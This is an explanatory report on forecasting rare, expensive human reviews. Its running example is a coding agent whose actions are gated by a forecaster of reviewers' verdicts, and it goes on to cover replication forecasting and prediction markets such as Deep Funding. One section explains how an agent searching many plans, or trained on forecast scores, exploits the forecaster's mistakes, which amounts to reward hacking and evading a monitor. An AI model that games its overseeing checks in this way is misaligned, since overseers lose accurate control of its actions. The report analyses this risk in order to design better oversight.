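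Engineers can test the forecaster with fewer reviews by planting failures, as the research vendor did with the paid testers. If the forecaster catches all 100 planted failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the share of similar failures it misses. But engineers can only plant failures they think of, and the result doesn't show how often real ones occur.

### A few long reviews or many short ones

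A company training a forecaster has to choose between many short reviews and fewer long ones, since it could buy ten half-hour reviews for the price of one five-hour review. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, makes a case for long reviews. He expects much of the risk from AI to come from models that are not much smarter than people. People could probably understand any single action by such a model if a project spent its whole budget on examining it, but they miss dangerous actions because they have so little time for each. If larger models also learn more from each example, it may be best to train them on "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use now.

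The commenters mostly questioned what it means to understand an action. One gave the example of an AI solving a maze, where a single left turn makes sense only as part of the whole route. A reply described a coding agent that submits a change to a program. The reviewer can read everything the agent did and needs to know only how good the change is and whether it does harm, not what the best possible change would be. If reviewers have to reconstruct the whole task to judge one command, the company might as well sample whole tasks and get verdicts on all their steps. Another commenter pointed to work on debate between AI systems, where some arguments are hard to check for reasons that have little to do with budget. The only comment that cited evidence on the premise about learning supported Shlegeris, citing a study in which larger reinforcement learning models needed fewer samples.

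Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off on yes-or-no tasks converted from multiple-choice and similar questions. They assumed a correct label costs $1 and a label from a small, less accurate model costs 10 cents. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture worked best around $256 to $512, and buying only correct labels worked best from about $1,024.

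If the same thresholds held for reviews, the company would reach the last stage after about ten days of long reviews. That estimate is optimistic, because the questions in these tests were close to material the models had seen in training, so the labels mainly had to bring out what the models knew. A review of a company's private code can depend on facts that no model knows in advance. Mallen and Belrose also started from data with equal numbers of both answers, whereas 1,000 random reviews of the agent would contain about 100 rejections and probably no serious failures.

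Mallen and Belrose's results on larger models fit Shlegeris's premise. On a broad exam-style test, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, while 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy after ten examples. Mallen and Belrose call the evidence weak, and the GPT-4o-mini result might be partly due to OpenAI's training methods.

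For measurement, it can be better to spend a review budget on more actions with fewer reviews of each. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt studied how to find the more accurate of two classifiers when labels contain errors. They proved that collecting one label each for more items works better than the common practice of collecting several labels per item and taking a majority vote. A company choosing between two forecasters should therefore have one engineer review each of 100 actions rather than have two engineers review each of 50. This doesn't justify replacing long reviews with quick looks, because nearly every quick look will miss a fault that takes hours to find.

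Some work uses weaker human input. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use specialists who can only rule an answer out, such as a cardiologist who can tell that a disease is unrelated to the heart. They calculate how many of these partial labels are needed to match the precision of ordinary labels, and show how to combine the two. Omitting expert labels on the hard cases is riskier. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels or only labels on easy cases, and none performed reliably on the three realistic difficulties they set up.

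### When the agent optimises against the forecaster

All these calculations apply only to the actions the agent was taking when reviewers sampled them. A forecaster can be very accurate on those actions and still fail once the agent starts looking for plans that the forecaster rates highly.

Suppose the forecaster overrates 1 percent of bad plans, giving them more than 0.95, and correctly marks down the other 99 percent. An agent that proposes one bad plan gets it past the software 1 percent of the time. If the agent instead generates 100 bad plans and submits the one with the highest forecast, the chance that at least one is overrated is

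1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

assuming that the errors are independent. With 500 plans it is over 99 percent. The forecaster is exactly as accurate as before, but the search has picked out its mistakes.

Training an agent to earn high forecasts will reinforce whatever raises them, including plans that the forecaster misjudges. The agent doesn't have to intend this. A simple example is a cleaning robot that sweeps the mess under the rug.

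The company therefore has to draw its reviews from the agent's current actions. Prediction-powered inference also depends on this, because it assumes that the forecaster's errors on the reviewed actions are typical of its errors on the rest. A random sample of today's actions meets that condition, but last month's reviews may not. If overrated bad plans grow to 5 percent of all actions, the first day's 100 reviews will almost certainly include one, as Bodkin and colleagues' audit arithmetic implies. If they grow to only 0.1 percent, the chance of reviewing one is about 10 percent a day.

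Slow reviews add to the damage. Shlegeris notes that training an AI system while it works is less effective when labels arrive late. If a verdict takes three days, the agent takes another 300,000 actions before it arrives. The company could find the forecaster's mistakes earlier by running the agent's search in a test environment and reviewing the highest-rated plans before the agent carries any of them out. After engineers retrain the forecaster on those mistakes, the search may find others, so they would have to repeat the test whenever the forecaster or the agent changes.

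A stronger agent can cause similar problems without searching for the forecaster's mistakes. The closest evidence is in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). Running a model on a full benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is expensive, so researchers predict its score from a few questions, using data from models already run on the whole set. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 questions for each new model.

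Prediction worked well when the new models resembled the old ones. Averaging a model's results on 50 random questions missed its true score by 4.8 percentage points on average, and the best method missed by 2.7. Zhang and colleagues then trained the methods on only the weaker half of the models and used them to predict the scores of the top 30 percent. The simple average's error was about the same, at 4.6 points, but the previously best method's error rose to 12.8.

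Only one method still beat the simple average overall. It is closely related to prediction-powered inference and uses the 50 random questions to correct its own predictions. Its error was 12.6 percent smaller than the simple average's with 50 questions, but only 2.3 percent smaller with 200.

If the company replaces its agent with a stronger one, the same kind of correction will keep its estimate of the overall approval rate unbiased. But the correction can't fix the forecasts for individual actions, which the software uses to allow or block each one. So the company would need enough new reviews of the stronger agent's actions to test and retrain the forecaster before relying on the old threshold of 0.95.

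## How well costly human verdicts have been forecast

The earlier sampling calculations used an invented forecaster with 78 percent less squared error than one that always reports the average. Since 2018, researchers have tested forecasts of slow human judgements about quantities, politicians' statements, history and published science. Where their results allow the same comparison, the forecasters reduced the error by far less.

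### What people say after more thought

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to judge the probability that statements were true. Some statements were about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and volunteers had to judge these without looking anything up. Others were by American politicians and journalists. Professional fact-checkers had already rated these, and volunteers could research them online. For each quantity, volunteers gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next minute, and then had three more minutes to settle on a final answer. For the political statements, the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The team collected about 26,500 probabilities, 70 percent of them about quantities.

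The algorithms had to predict a particular person's final answer. Because these slow answers are expensive in real life, the team also ran versions that withheld most of them during training. In the strictest version, the algorithms trained on about 3 percent of the final answers and many of the quick ones. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Forecast | Political statements | Quantities |
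|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, trained with all slow answers | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm, trained with about 3 percent of them | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| The average answer people give when the claim is true, or when it is false | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| The correct answer, with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |

With all the slow answers, the best algorithm removed 29 percent of the error on quantities and 10 percent on political statements. With only 3 percent of those answers, it removed 19 and 7 percent, respectively. The last row shows that a forecaster that always gave the correct answer with certainty did much worse than one that always gave 50 percent, because the volunteers were often unsure or wrong. To forecast a verdict, a model has to predict what the reviewer will conclude, which depends only partly on the truth.

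The algorithm with the lowest error in most versions used only other people's answers to the same question, not the question's wording or the person's identity. The coding company could not use such a forecaster, because nobody has yet reviewed an action when the agent proposes it. Evans and colleagues tried language models that used the wording of the questions, but with fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the models of the time mostly memorised the training data. Current models would probably do much better.

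Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good testing ground, a problem that a better model would not fix. Extra time changed people's answers less than the team had hoped. The team also could not rule out that the best two thirds of the volunteers were equally skilled, which left the algorithms little to learn about individuals. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, a research organisation that took part, describes judgements that take five hours each, but the slowest ones in the data took eight minutes at most, and volunteers could stop sooner. The team relied on volunteers because it struggled to design a payment scheme that would keep paid online workers from entering 50 percent every time or looking up the answers.

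### One researcher's verdicts on a history book

A later experiment, which used a single trusted rater, came much closer to Gooen's design. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019), forecasters tried to predict the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She picked 10 claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down an initial probability distribution for how likely it was to be true.

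The organisers then recruited 19 forecasters through a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. The forecasters predicted the distribution she would give after researching a claim for about 45 minutes. The organisers paid them a base sum plus a bonus for beating the group's combined forecast. Nobody knew which claims she would investigate until a random draw later selected eight of the 10.

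The combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, and her own three-minute estimates scored about −4. For a yes-or-no question, these scores correspond roughly to giving 70 percent and 5 percent to the outcome that happened. A group of crowdworkers the organisers later hired online also scored about −4.

Counting everyone's time, a combined forecast cost 20 percent more than asking Van Nostrand herself. The organisers estimated that a dollar spent on the 19 forecasters bought about 73 percent as much information as a dollar spent on her, so the forecasts supplied nearly 90 percent as much information per claim as she did. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have cost much less, although the first person to forecast was usually one of the best.

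The gap between −0.5 and −4 probably exaggerates how well the forecasters anticipated her research. A logarithmic score heavily penalises a narrow distribution that misses the answer, and the organisers suspected that much of the gain came from forecasters being less certain than she was in her initial estimates. The comparison with the crowdworkers is also uneven, because the crowdworkers put in less effort, did not know whose verdicts they were predicting, and used only simple distributions.

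Van Nostrand reviewed 80 percent of the claims, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether people keep working when a review is unlikely. It also covers only eight verdicts by one person about one book. Before deciding, she read the forecasters' notes, after the organisers had removed all probabilities and general opinions. The sources in those notes could still have led her to the conclusions the forecasters expected, and the organisers raised the possibility of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In two smaller trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted her verdicts poorly.

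Her verdicts at least seem to have been stable. She spent another three hours on each of two randomly chosen claims and, a week later, reread her notes on the other claims and judged those claims again. The organisers found her highly consistent.

One commenter asked why a manager would not just pay people for whatever research she found useful. She could then reward someone for showing her that she was biased, whereas a forecaster earns the most by predicting the biased verdict. The organisers worried that the verdicts easiest to forecast may matter least. In their example, a venture capitalist turns down 99 of every 100 start-ups, so forecasters who always predict a rejection are right 99 percent of the time but miss the one investment that makes the money. The same problem arises with an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless.

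### Whether a study will replicate

Researchers replicate a study by repeating it with new data, which can take far longer than reading the original paper. A replication is an experiment rather than a human opinion, but it is also costly, and forecasters can be asked about many more papers than anyone will ever replicate. SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), collected such forecasts on a large scale.

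*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and checks them against 37 replications. This is a review rate of about 1.2 percent, far closer to the proposed scheme than Van Nostrand's 80 percent. One team, Replication Markets, ran paid surveys and let participants trade assets tied to the results. The other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically.

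Given a pair of claims of which only one replicated, each team's forecasts ranked that one higher about 76 percent of the time. As yes-or-no predictions, Replication Markets' forecasts were right 73 percent of the time and repliCATS's 68 percent. Tyner and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 151 of the 274 claims they tested replicated, so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. The 73 percent figure is based on only 37 outcomes, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way.

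*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), an announcement by the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated the replications, gives accuracies of 76 and 78 percent for the teams' best-performing measures. *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of one team's data, mentions 38 methods of combining people's answers, so there were many chances for one of them to do well by luck.

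Expert knowledge may add little to forecasts based on published statistics. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared expert prediction markets with a simple statistical calculation in forecasting the results of replications of 70 studies. The mean squared error was 0.220 for the markets and 0.216 for the calculation. These errors are 12 and 14 percent lower than the 0.25 that results from always forecasting 50 percent.

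Machines have been worse than people at predicting replications, though they are improving. None of the three automated systems built for SCORE predicted them consistently well. In 2025, the Center for Open Science opened a public competition to see whether others could do better. Teams trained their systems on past replication results, then gave each new claim a probability of replicating.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams | Teams with an error below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths |
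|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 32 points |

These results count only each team's best model in each round, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they overstate how well the teams could forecast. The organisers released the first round's outcomes before the second round, which may explain part of the sudden improvement, but seven new teams had also joined.

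The third round drew its claims from a different project, on health behaviour. Of these, 46 percent replicated, compared with 52 and 55 percent in the first two rounds, and the claims the models rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. With 41 claims, chance may account for some of this. If the coding company's forecaster made the same kind of error after a change in the agent's work, bad actions would score above the 0.95 threshold. The Center for Open Science wants errors to stay consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated forecasts a workable way to evaluate research.

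People and machines can also forecast together. For *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained automated traders on the outcomes of 402 replications and let them trade alongside people on 30 new claims. The people read the full papers, while the automated traders used 41 features, such as the reported statistics and facts about the authors. The mixed markets matched or beat markets of automated traders alone in most fields, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five claims, so the differences between fields may be due to chance.

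### AI raters and expert reviewers

Language models look much better when the test is whether they agree with an expert who has read the same document. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro rate 60 working papers in economics and social science on seven criteria. They compared its ratings with those that paid experts had given on the same criteria for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. On overall quality, the model's ranking of the papers agreed with an expert's at least as well as two experts' rankings agreed with each other. The model was given a single prompt and did not search for anything or revise its answer.

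The model's written criticisms were less dependable, and on some papers they missed concerns that the experts had raised. The model also gave fewer very high or very low ratings than the experts did. Klotzbücher and colleagues count this as a failure. It is one for a reviewer, but a forecaster that is unsure what a reviewer will say should give less extreme ratings than the reviewer does, because that lowers its expected squared error. The model was rating the papers itself, so the study does not show whether it was cautious by the right amount for a forecaster. Too much caution would keep nearly every forecast below 0.95 and block most of the coding agent's work.

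*GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks built from professionals' actual work. It relies mainly on experts comparing work side by side, but also provides an experimental automated grader for 220 of the tasks. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a short note on the results, the grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. The grader is based on GPT-5 and was less reliable on work by capable OpenAI models, which is a reason to be careful about building the forecaster and the agent from the same model.

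A gap of five points makes the grader look nearly as good as it could be, but a forecaster can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that each comparison has two possible outcomes and that, on every one, 82.4 percent of experts would prefer the same piece of work. Two experts picked at random then agree

0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71

or 71 percent of the time. A forecaster that always named the majority's choice would match a random expert 82.4 percent of the time, well above the grader's 66. If the experts were instead unanimous on 42 percent of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 71 percent of the time, and no forecaster could do better than 71.

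To find out which case it is in, the company would need several engineers to review some of the same actions independently. Repeated reviews are a poor way to choose between two forecasters, as Dorner and Hardt showed, but they are the only direct way to learn how much of a forecaster's error comes from the reviewers.

### Sending doubtful items to people

An AI rater can also pass items to people when it is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models' answers were accurate. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its rating was the most common result, and its confidence was the share of results that agreed with that rating.

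The AI rater matched the reference labels from high-quality human raters on 87.7 percent of the sentences. People recruited online matched them 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. These results bear on Christiano's proposed comparison between an AI and a person on the spot, both trying to anticipate a more careful judgement. The AI did clearly better here, though checking a sentence is much simpler than reviewing a change to a company's software.

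But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the people's majority vote was right more often than the AI, 71.3 percent of the time compared with 60.5 percent. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its conclusion, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. However, a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

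In a later round, after practice, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and showing people evidence no longer measurably helped on the doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

If people review only the doubtful items, the AI rater's confident mistakes go uncorrected. The rater made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so, more than half, were on sentences that no person would have checked. The company would therefore still need some random reviews to find out how often its forecaster makes confident mistakes.

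Cost is the other obstacle. The doubtful sentences were 15 percent of the total. Reviewing 15 percent of the agent's actions at $500 each would cost the coding company $7.5 million a day, so it could have people review only a much smaller share.

Another way to save money is to ask people for only part of a review. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence. An AI model rated all ten, and a formula chose which ones to ask people about. The formula favours an aspect if people's ratings of it vary from paper to paper in ways the AI's ratings miss, and if that variation affects the overall score. It doesn't matter if the AI is always too generous by the same amount, because a constant error is easy to subtract.

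Human ratings of three aspects of a paper predicted its average reviewer score almost as well as human ratings of all ten, on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. This result is probably too favourable, because Tan and colleagues did not ask reviewers about separate aspects but had a language model extract the ratings from finished reviews. Someone asked about only three aspects might not read the paper as closely as someone writing a full review. For the table deletion, the equivalent would be to ask an engineer only whether any program still uses the table, though answering that may be most of the work of a full review anyway.

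### Quick ratings and long deliberation

People in the first round of Jain and colleagues' study spent about two and a half minutes rating each sentence, while the coding company's reviews take five hours. A quick rating depends mostly on what is visible in the item, which is also available to the model. In a long review, an engineer may run the code, trace what depends on it and discover something that was not in the proposal.

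The forecaster's error can be divided accordingly. Let *m* be the average verdict that reviewers would reach on all the actions that look the same to the forecaster. Its mean squared error is then

E[(v − p)²] = E[(m − p)²] + E[(v − m)²]

The first term on the right is error from the forecaster's misjudgement, which more training can reduce. The second is the error that even the best possible forecast from the same information would have. For quick ratings, it comes largely from raters disagreeing or being careless, and a majority vote removes some of it. For long reviews, it also comes from everything that only the investigation would uncover. The forecaster can reduce that part by doing its own research, though this takes resources.

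A model can imitate quick judgements fairly well and still fail to predict the slow verdict. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe the three automated systems they designed for the SCORE programme to predict experts' assessments of whether claims would replicate. The systems matched the general pattern of those assessments modestly well, but they could not tell the claims that replicated from the ones that did not. This may be partly because the imitation was only modest. The experts were also often wrong, so even a perfect copy of their assessments would have been a weak guide to which claims replicated.

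High overall accuracy can hide this failure. Suppose a five-minute look and a five-hour review would give the same verdict on 97 percent of the coding agent's actions. A forecaster that perfectly predicts the five-minute look would be 97 percent accurate at predicting the long review, but it would be wrong every time the long review changes the verdict, and those are the cases that justify paying for long reviews. The company could detect this by having an engineer record a five-minute verdict before each long review, then scoring the forecaster separately on the cases where the two verdicts differ. At 100 long reviews a day, there would be about three such cases a day, or 90 a month.

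## Markets in which AI models bet on a jury's verdict

A company can open a market in which many AI models bet on each verdict. The market price serves as the company's forecast, so the company does not have to pick one forecaster in advance. A model can bet against the price if its own estimate differs, or stay out if it has nothing to add.

### How bets become a forecast

Suppose the coding company opens a market on whether a reviewer would approve the table deletion. An UP token pays $1 if the reviewer approves, and a DOWN token pays $1 if the reviewer rejects. If UP costs $0.90, a trader that puts the chance of approval at 0.97 expects to gain by buying, and its purchases raise the price.

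On a stock exchange, every buyer needs a seller. Few traders would be looking at any one deletion, so the company would use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade both tokens and raises the price of whichever one traders buy. A standard version is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold *u* UP tokens and *d* DOWN tokens, the price of UP is

e^(u/b) / (e^(u/b) + e^(d/b))

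The company chooses *b*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. A trader that moves the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ earns *b* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the reviewer approves and *b* ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] if the reviewer rejects. This profit is *b* times the improvement in the logarithmic score, so a trader maximizes its average profit by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability of approval.

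With *b* = $100, a trader who moves the price from 0.90 to 0.97 pays $120.40 for about 128 UP tokens. The trader gains $7.49 if the reviewer approves and loses the $120.40 otherwise. If the correct probability of approval is 0.97, the expected profit is $3.65. Pushing the price to 0.99 would cut that to $2.34.

A trader that agrees with the current price earns nothing. The company loses only *b* times the total improvement between the opening price and the closing price, however many traders take part. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets run this way forecast more accurately than markets in which traders deal with each other, especially on questions with little activity.

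The choice of *b* matters most when traders have little money. If *b* is $100, spending about $22 moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60. If *b* is $10,000, spending the same $22 moves it only to 0.501, so the market's forecast is almost the same as the opening price.

The company could refund all bets on actions that nobody reviews. But at a review rate of one in a thousand, a trader that spends $0.20 on research per action needs an expected profit of $200 on each reviewed action to break even. In the example, that requires a *b* of about $5,500 and a stake of about $6,600. Betting this way on all 100,000 daily actions would require the trader to put up $660 million a day and wait for nearly all of it to be refunded.

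### Buterin's case for distilled human judgement

In a November 2024 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed markets on human verdicts that are rarely obtained, and called the idea "distilled human judgement". As Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* summarises it, traders bet on what a trusted but expensive process, such as a jury or an expert appraisal, would decide, and organisers occasionally run the process to settle some of the bets. In a February 2025 essay, Buterin described a system in which people supply a few high-quality judgements, and AI models and other traders compete to extend them to everything else.

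AI makes small markets worth trading in. *From prediction markets to info finance*, Coinlive's reprint of the 2024 essay, says that skilled people will not spend time on detailed analysis to win a few hundred dollars, so markets with little money in them have tended to work badly. Buterin expected AI traders to produce fairly good information even where the bets total $10. Any subsidy such a market still needed would be small. Rare reviews offset part of this saving, because each bet that settles has to pay for the research on many that don't.

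### The Deep Funding contract

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a way to use markets to divide donations among the open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on. A jury compares some of the projects, and traders bet on its conclusions. There are three sets of markets. The first divides the fund among the main projects. The second estimates each project's originality, which is the share of credit due to its own work. The third divides the remaining credit among the project's dependencies, which are the other people's code it uses. A project with a weight of 10 percent in a $350,000 fund and an originality of 80 percent keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies.

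The originality market works as follows.

1. A trader exchanges $1 for a full set of evaluation tokens, one for each project. If the jury is to evaluate *s* projects, the token for each of those projects pays 1/*s* dollars and the others pay nothing. A full set therefore always pays back $1.
2. The trader can split a project's evaluation token into an UP token and a DOWN token. If the jury gives the project an originality of *v*, UP pays the fraction *v* of what the evaluation token would have paid, and DOWN pays the rest.
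3. Traders swap these tokens through an automated market maker, which quotes the prices of UP and DOWN in evaluation tokens instead of dollars.
4. The jury evaluates its *s* projects, and the tokens pay out.

Suppose there are ten projects, the jury will evaluate two, and a trader puts in $100. It receives 100 evaluation tokens for each project, each worth 50 cents if the jury evaluates that project. The trader expects project A to score 0.8, but an UP token for A costs 0.6 evaluation tokens. If its own trade doesn't move the price, it can swap its 100 evaluation tokens for about 167 UP tokens. If the jury evaluates A and gives it 0.8, the UP tokens pay $66.67, while the original tokens would have paid $50. If the jury evaluates two other projects, the tokens for A are worthless, but the trader's evaluation tokens for those two pay back its $100.

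The same $100 can therefore back bets on all ten projects. The coding company's trader would need about $660,000 instead of $660 million, because bets on only 100 of the day's actions can pay out.

Pricing UP in evaluation tokens also means that traders don't need to know how likely a review is. If the jury will evaluate a project with probability *q*, the values of the tokens are

evaluation token: q/s

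UP token: q × E[v | evaluated]/s

and the ratio between them is E[*v* | evaluated], the score that traders expect if the jury evaluates the project. When the jury picks projects at random, being picked reveals nothing about a project, so this equals E[*v*]. The price is then an estimate of the verdict on every project, including those that no juror will ever look at. Yeung and colleagues compare the traders to students who have to study every topic because any of them might come up in the exam.

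Yet their plan is to evaluate projects whose prices are volatile, or for which somebody pays. Suppose half of a group of projects would score 0.8 and half 0.4, and traders can't tell them apart. Under random evaluation, UP would cost 0.6. If the better projects' owners pay for an evaluation five times as often as the others, the expected score of an evaluated project is

(5 × 0.8 + 0.4)/6 = 0.73

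and the whole group keeps 73 percent of its credit instead of 60. As with reviewers who choose their own cases, the forecasters are accurately predicting an unrepresentative set of verdicts.

Yeung and colleagues expect few paid evaluations, because the threat of one should deter people from distorting prices. But if evaluations are rare, a handful of paid ones could settle most of the bets. The organisers could use random and paid evaluations for different purposes, as the IRS does with its two kinds of audit. Random evaluations would settle the bets, while a paid evaluation would only correct the funding of the project concerned, which the design already allows.

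The market that divides the fund among the main projects has no such condition. The jury gives every project a weight, and each project's token pays out according to that weight. The market therefore serves to remove noise, not to extend the jury's judgement to projects it hasn't judged. Traders don't know which jurors will decide, so the price should reflect an average over the juries that might have been chosen. Yeung and colleagues argue that if the organisers conceal who the jurors are, the price will leave out their biases too. That holds only for biases that differ from one jury to another. If most jurors overrate famous projects, a trader can profit from this without knowing who the jurors are.

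### From a contest to a market

Deep Funding began as a contest, and its first version covered a network of about 4,300 code repositories, where projects store their code, linked by their dependencies. Between 50 and 70 jurors answered questions about a small part of this network, such as which of two dependencies mattered more to a project and by how much. Model builders submitted weights for the whole network without knowing which answers the organisers had. The models closest to the jury's answers won prizes and determined the final weights.

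Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for replacing the contest with a market. The contest encouraged builders to enter many versions of a model in the hope that one would win. It also required them to supply weights for every repository, including ones they knew nothing about, whereas a trader can bet on just a few. A market can run repeatedly with less work by the organisers, and the payouts come from the money in the market instead of a new prize each time.

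In late 2025 the organisers ran both systems side by side on 45 repositories, using about 700 comparisons by expert jurors. Their later progress report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, says the contest drew 30 entries and traders put more than $10,000 into the market. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three lost a little.

The organisers also supplied about $44,000 to the market maker and got back about $38,000. They describe the $6,000 difference as the price of the information, assuming that trading brought the weights closer to the jury's. The loss is some evidence that it did, because, fees aside, traders as a group can take money from a market maker of this kind only by moving prices towards the eventual verdict.

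For its next round, Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, set aside $350,000 for the market to divide among 98 repositories. Before trading began, the model that had won the trial picked 80 of 201 new candidates, from which the organisers removed those that broke the round's rules. The model also supplied the opening prices for the main projects.

When the organisers wrote their report, traders had bet only $1,500. Unless much more followed, that one model's weights would largely determine who got the $350,000. The organisers acknowledge in general terms that prices barely move when the market maker has too much money and swing wildly when it has too little. They were asking for more traders and jurors, and planned to settle the bets after Gitcoin's next round.

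A related contest shows that models can forecast some funding decisions well. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes 11 models whose builders had 36 hours to predict how an earlier Gitcoin round would divide $1.5 million. The best had a typical error of 0.016 in a project's share, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. That round depended largely on donations from the public, and the models could learn from the number of donors and the amounts they gave in earlier rounds, whereas models predicting a jury's opinion of an unfamiliar repository have no such history to learn from.

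### Sparse juries and published answers

Allan Niemerg built the app that collected the jury's answers for the $350,000 round. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he reports that jurors in the earlier phase disagreed 40 percent of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. The median juror said the better project was worth five times as much as the other, but in the set of weights that best fitted all the answers, the median ratio was only 1.8.

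He concludes that jurors exaggerate by a factor of about three. But disagreement among jurors might explain most of the gap. Suppose 72 percent of jurors say that A is worth five times as much as B, and 28 percent say that B is worth five times as much as A. Two jurors picked at random would then disagree 40 percent of the time. Averaging all the answers on the logarithmic scale that Deep Funding uses would give a ratio of about 2, even if every juror meant exactly what they said.

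With so few answers, one juror can redirect a lot of money. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it, which helped give Solidity about a quarter of all the funding under the fitted weights. Jurors could not see such effects in the old app.

More jurors would help, but they are hard to recruit. After a public launch that Buterin promoted, about 50 people logged in to the new app and about 20 finished. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally, and the best of it came from sessions in which an organiser sat down with a project's maintainer. A three-person committee, set up as a stopgap, then decides which answers are reasoned well enough to count, so traders are forecasting the committee's choices as well as the jury's opinions.

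To make judging easier, Niemerg's app shows jurors an AI model's recommendation beside each pair of projects. For dependencies, it fills in all the weights, and maintainers correct those they disagree with, typically four to seven. Niemerg reports that this made the task far less tiring and that the AI usually identified the most important dependencies. But the weights he generated for this purpose also served as the market's opening prices. If maintainers leave most of them unchanged, the verdict will confirm the forecast, which is what Dai warned against.

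In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a collection of model builders' own accounts, one entrant says he treated the pre-filled weights as the strongest guide to the jury because most jurors probably changed only a few. Another trained a model on 45 features of the code and its authors, and the AI's ranking of the dependencies accounted for 60 percent of the model's predictive gain.

These entrants competed to divide the credit for 83 repositories among 3,677 dependencies. About a week before the deadline, the organisers published the jury's weights for the three repositories that determined the public leaderboard scores. One entrant copied the published weights and cut his error on those three almost to zero. Another had made more than 50 submissions without getting his error below 0.27. He then studied his mistakes on the three repositories, wrote prompts that explained why particular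 dependencies mattered, and reduced his error to 0.075.

Those scores are almost no guide to performance on the other 80 repositories. A better guide is how a model does on a repository left out of its training. The 45-feature model missed each dependency's weight by 0.003 on average when it had trained on other dependencies of the same repository, and by 0.015 when it had not. The larger error adds up to about 1.9 over the three repositories. The entrant who relied on the pre-filled weights reported a total error of 1.04 for those weights alone. If both totals measure error in the same way, the trained model did worse on an unfamiliar repository than the AI weights it started from.

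The entrant who reached 0.075 also built a model that was not tailored to the three repositories. On a repository it had not been fitted to, its errors added up to about 0.38, so 19 percent of that repository's money would go to the wrong dependencies. That may be acceptable for donations. But all these tests used just three repositories, and in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* an entrant who had competed before complained that the jurors' signal was "even sparser and weaker" this time. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a competitor in the earlier contest called overfitting the biggest risk and used no outside data.

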